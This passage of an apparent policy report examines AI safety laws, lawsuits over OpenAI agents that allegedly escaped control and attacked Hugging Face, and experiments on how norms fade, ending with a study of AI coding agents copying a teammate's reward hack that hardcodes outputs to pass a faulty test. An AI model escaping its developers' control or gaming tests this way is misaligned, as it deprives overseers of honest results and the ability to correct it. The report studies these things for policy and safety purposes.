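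The law's incident-reporting requirement also has a gap. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the July attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but not when the deception occurs in tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack, the largest known escape of AI agents.

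The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as high-risk, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model undermining its developers. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

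OpenAI both wrote the rule and was the first to interpret it, much as the military does when it decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. In OpenAI's case, though, California's attorney general can ask a court to reject the company's interpretation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The small fine is another weakness. If a breach has a 20% chance of being fined, as assumed in the first section, a $1 million penalty adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of a breach. For a company with $40 billion in sales, a European fine of 3% of sales adds $240 million.

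### New York's weaker second draft

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators had agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

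New York's amended law drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York, like the EU, softened its statute before anyone had to comply with it.

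A law is easier to weaken or repeal before it takes effect, because no office has built its routine around it and nobody would lose a protection they have already used. The companies that will have to pay for it, however, already know that they will.

### Attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot do this by executive order alone.

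In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. That autumn supporters tried to add a preemption clause to the annual defense bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the clause (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out of the final act.

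President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. It gave officials ways to pressure California, but it left SB 53 in force.

The states kept legislating, and by October 2026 Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general override of these state laws. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that Democrats won back control of Congress in the November midterms and want more regulation. The new majority could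 still agree to a federal law that replaces the state ones, perhaps with stricter rules.

Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025, but the attempts to override state AI laws still failed. Requiring several bodies to agree protected these laws even under one-party control, partly because some Republican senators and state officials wanted to keep their states' power to regulate, whatever they thought of California's law.

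### How the changes compare

| Change | Time taken | Who had to agree | What the public could see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the White House memo for civilian agencies, 2025 | 70 days | The budget director, on the president's order | The order to revise it, but no draft |
| Withdrawal of the national security framework, 2026 | Took effect on signing | The president | No formal notice |
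| Removal of Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Up to the company | Anthropic's leaders and board | No formal notice |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk duties, 2025–26 | About eight months | Parliament and the Council, on the Commission's proposal | The proposal, the amendments and the votes |
| Softening of New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | About nine months | The governor and both chambers | The bills, but little of the bargaining |
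| Federal override of state AI laws | Not achieved in more than 18 months | Both chambers and the president | Bills, letters and a recorded vote |

The statutes took longer to change, and opponents had a chance to object before the change took effect. They blocked the change in the Senate, and in Brussels they got fixed dates instead of a condition that might have gone unmet for a long time.

A rule can also weaken early if people expect it to be delayed or dropped. From November 2025, companies preparing for Article 14 knew the deadline would probably move. A company that had budgeted €2 million for oversight tools, for example, could spend the money elsewhere and expect no penalty. Staff in the Pentagon's civilian harm program similarly stopped investing in a rule they expected to lose.

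### Enforcing a promise through consumer law

Older laws against unfair or deceptive business practices offer another way to hold a company to a voluntary promise. The promise stays non-binding, but the company breaks the law if it misleads people about whether it keeps the promise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal version, has done this with privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. No law had required Facebook to make that statement, but the company settled by accepting a binding order on its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, one of the largest penalties the US government had ever imposed on a company.

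The FTC is now investigating AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing the two companies. The agency also asked for marketing materials, according to an Axios report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could compare those materials with what the companies did.

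California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private groups that have lost money or property can sue under it, but they can win only court orders and restitution, not damages. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models.

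Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. To show a loss, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so that part of the case is plausible. Halting an entire line of research under a general business law would be a much larger step for a judge.

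The nonprofits rely more on the companies' warnings than on their promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's share prospectus on the scale of a possible catastrophe. Now that such statements are being used in a lawsuit, company lawyers may advise executives to say less about the risks.

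California's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, is a clearer case of enforcing a promise. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI instead missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

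OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps may persuade a judge that new orders are unnecessary, but they do not answer the claim that the company's earlier assurances were false.

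The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, the statute California wrote for frontier AI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. The suit names both OpenAI's foundation and its company, so if a judge found that each had misled a million Californians, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion each, or $5 billion in total. Judges have wide discretion and would probably set a far lower figure, but OpenAI may still face a larger penalty under this general law against deception than under SB 53.

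A lawsuit can also change a company's conduct before any ruling. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and on September 28 it asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the filing and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack and the federal investigation.

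Consumer law punishes dishonesty, so it does little about a promise that a company openly withdraws. Anthropic announced that it was ending its promise to pause and explained why, which would make a claim of deception hard to win. OpenAI allegedly left its assurance in place while doing something else. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise companies to make fewer and vaguer promises.

Companies that agree with each other to strengthen a norm also risk being sued under competition law. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. A statute requiring a pause would largely remove that risk, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with the others.

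## Experiments on how group habits survive turnover, penalties and bad examples

Experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which lets them isolate its effect. In real cases, several things tend to change at once, so their effects can rarely be separated. Anthropic, for instance, gave several reasons for dropping its promise to pause, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

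These experiments leave out most of what strained norms in the real cases. Participants had little money at stake, and the longest experiment lasted 20 weeks. No group lost business to a rival firm that ignored the norm, and no leader could dismiss the people who upheld it. The results are therefore better evidence of how a habit can weaken than of how quickly one would weaken in a company or an army.

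### When members leave one at a time

In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People asked how far it moved cannot check their answer, so they rely on what others say. In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to create a false tradition. In one version, three of the four people calling out estimates were plants who secretly worked for the experimenters. The plants said 15 or 16 inches, while people without this influence said about 4. After each round an ordinary participant replaced one plant, so by the fourth round no plants remained. The experimenters then kept replacing the longest-serving member. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the planted estimate still had an effect for about four or five generations after the last plant left.

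The tradition faded without anyone deciding to abandon it, because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from. If each generation keeps 70% of the gap between the inherited estimate and the one people would make on their own, a 12-inch gap shrinks to 8.4 inches after one generation and about 2 inches after five. A safety norm could fade in the same way, with each group of new staff slightly less strict than the people who trained them, and outsiders would have no decision to object to.

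In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif argued that Jacobs and Campbell had planted an unrealistic norm, because their plants' estimates had stayed within one inch while natural estimates spread over about seven. MacNeil and Sherif gave their own plants a seven-inch range and compared a moderate norm with an extreme one. Groups of four high school students made 30 estimates each per generation. The plants left one by one, and the researchers then followed eight more generations.

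| Generation after the last plant left | Newcomer's estimates within the planted range of 9–15 inches | Newcomer's estimates within the planted range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 55% |
| Fourth | 70% | 5% |
| Eighth | 25% | 0% |

From the fourth generation on, the groups that had learned the moderate norm also gave higher estimates than those that had learned the extreme one, even though the moderate norm was lower. The experimenters ran only two groups under each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two norms is very large.

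How long a group habit lasts also depends on how much effort it takes. In 1971 Karl Weick and David Gilfillan asked groups of three men to each give a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, so that the numbers added up to a target. At least 25 systems would work. An easy one might split the target as evenly as possible, with earlier players taking the larger shares, so that 17 becomes 6, 6 and 5. The experimenters taught each group either an easy system or a needlessly complicated one, then replaced one member at a time for 11 generations. Groups taught a complicated system had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, while those taught an easy system kept it to the end, although other systems were just as easy.

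MacNeil and Sherif report that the experimenters told every newcomer which system the group was supposed to use. The complicated system still failed in practice. A rule that a person must approve each action of a fast machine has the same weakness, because following it takes effort every time. A rule to keep a log is more likely to last, since software can make logging almost effortless.

How people understand the setting also affects what they pass on. In 1977, Lynne Zucker ran another moving-light experiment in which she varied how the setting was described to participants. Some were told only that they would be making estimates with another person. Others were told that they belonged to an organization whose work would continue as its members came and went. A third group was also told that one member, who was secretly working with the experimenter, held the office of "Light Operator".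 Participants passed the inflated estimate to newcomers most faithfully when it came from an officeholder, and least faithfully when it came from just another person. Those who had learned it from an officeholder also changed their estimates least when someone later gave lower ones.

The Light Operator could not offer Zucker's participants pay or promotion, so the title alone made the estimate seem like part of the job. A company that gives someone the title of safety officer may get some of the same benefit, but only while someone holds the post. It could lose some of that benefit if it dismisses safety staff or splits up their teams.

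Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, lists three things that make an organization's routines harder to change: written work rules, a long history, and other tasks that depend on them. A review step that can't be skipped in the purchasing software should outlast one that a manager has to remember. But a lasting practice can still be wrong, as when Zucker's groups preserved a false estimate. Strategic Air Command's checklists also kept its missile codes at eight zeros for years.

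How veterans pass on their knowledge can matter as much as their titles. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher in which successive pairs played a game for money. The players earned money only if they chose the same option, but each option favored a different player. Pairs who got advice from their predecessors, with reasons, settled into long periods of agreement, while pairs who saw only what earlier players had chosen and earned kept fluctuating. A safety team that leaves records but no explanations may pass on very little.

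Most of these groups also changed membership slowly, so newcomers had experienced members to copy. MacNeil and Sherif give a real example of faster change. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" After a year of war, only a few old-timers still did. Draftees had arrived in large numbers, and the custom made little sense to them. An AI company that doubles its staff in a year is more like that army than like the laboratory groups.

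### When a fine replaces disapproval

Zucker also argued that penalties tend to weaken an established practice, because using them implies that people have attractive alternatives. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested the effect of adding a penalty to an obligation that had none. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4 p.m. If parents were late, a teacher had to stay with the child.

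For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six of the centers, chosen at random, posted a notice that parents who came more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70. The other four changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centers withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The averages below come from the researchers' figures for each center.

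| Period | Late pick-ups per week, six centers with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine, weeks 1–4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine, weeks 5–16 | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine, weeks 17–20 | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The further rise in the last four weeks could be chance.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty for lateness was 10 shekels, and still knew this after the fine ended. Before the fine, they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place, because the contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not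 abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy.

The fine was close to what parents would have paid a babysitter for the same time, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

Another experiment by the same researchers gives some support to the second explanation. They paid four groups of people 60 shekels each to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. The group that was also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than the group offered no extra pay. The offer of a tiny payment seems to have made people treat the task as poorly paid work instead of an obligation.

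A legal penalty could displace a norm in a similar way if it is small and predictable and replaces a vaguer threat that people had taken seriously. In the first section's invented example, a firm that dropped a safety practice faced a 20% chance of a $100 million scandal, an expected loss of $20 million. A new law might add a $1 million fine but also make the breach look like a routine regulatory matter, reducing the cost of the scandal to $60 million. The expected loss would then fall to 20% of $61 million, or $12.2 million. A firm that spends $15 million a year on the practice would have kept it before the law but would drop it afterward.

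California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small enough to make this a real concern, although a court case could also make a breach more embarrassing. The risk is much lower with the interrogation statutes, because they ban methods outright and set no fine for using them.

But the day-care result may not be typical. In online survey experiments published in 2020, people read about a similar day-care center, and those who read about a fine said they would be late less often. A version about reporting income for tax gave the same result. Once the fine ended, people went back to their original answers, and there was very little sign that fines had weakened their sense of obligation. People can misjudge what they would do, so these surveys do not overturn the field experiment, but its ten centers in one city are weak support for a general rule. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept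 that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

Penalties can also support cooperation. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, which Mesoudi and Whiten describe, people decided how much money to put into a shared fund that benefited everyone in their group. They could join a group whose members could punish people who contributed too little, or a group without punishment. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first, but nearly everyone had joined it by the end. These players could see that the penalties protected them from freeloaders, whereas the parents in Haifa got no such benefit from the fine, which went to the center's owner.

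### When a determined minority refuses

Groups can also change a habit without any turnover or penalty if enough members refuse to follow it. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many members this takes. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, both members of a pair saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched. Players saw only their partners' answers, but each group settled on one name.

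The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same new name, whatever anyone else did. When these dissenters made up at least about 25% of a group, most of the others switched to the new name. Smaller minorities had almost no lasting effect.

A simple model shows why there might be a threshold. Suppose each ordinary player uses whichever name came up more often in their last five pairings. If 15% of the group are dissenters, an ordinary player has only about a 3% chance of hearing the new name at least three times in five. A few people switch, but the new name stalls at about 20% of the group. If 25% are dissenters, the chance starts at about 10%. Each switch makes the new name more common, which leads more players to switch, and it eventually takes over. Players with longer memories would need more dissenters to move them, so the threshold would not be 25% in every group.

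A committed minority can protect a safety norm or destroy it. In Centola's experiment, dissenters who made up about a quarter of a group could change the name it used for something. They couldn't be dismissed, and both names were equally easy to type. A safety check takes time, and a manager can dismiss someone who insists on it. If six people in a team of 24 insist on a check that the others skip, dismissing one of them cuts their share from 25% to 22%. A minority trying to restore the check would therefore probably need to be larger than a quarter, and one trying to get rid of it could be smaller.

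### When AI agents see a teammate cheat

AI agents now write and test much of the code that human staff used to handle, so their habits matter too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

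Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. For example, if the task was to add two numbers, the test might require 2 + 3 to equal 6. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing the test, or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat by adding a line that returned 6 whenever the inputs were 2 and 3, which every agent's instructions explicitly forbade.

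Some agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. These are the results from several of the experiments for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
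| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning that the test was faulty | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The rule against cheating was in force throughout, but compliance collapsed, partly, it seems, because agents treated having their code accepted as permission to cheat. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, cheated after reading a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

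Permission cannot fully explain the cheating, because a third of the agents still cheated after the reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat. The agents could also learn a method that worked from the record. When the record instead included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A manager who publicly punishes a shortcut may similarly teach it to people who had never thought of it.

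Warnings were much more effective before the system had accepted a cheat than after. In teams where one cheater's code carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before then.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, another 64 planted agents were honest, and nothing in the record was labeled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when the honest planted agents posted warnings. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among those without one. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the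 task.

Whether agents copied a cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company cannot assume that one developer's agents will always resist. All the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass. Agents have less reason to copy a cheat when honest work can succeed, so they would probably do so less often.

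Turnover reduced cheating in one of these experiments. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had been empty, the figure was 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A company can replace its agents far more easily than its staff, but the new agents may still read the old code. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.
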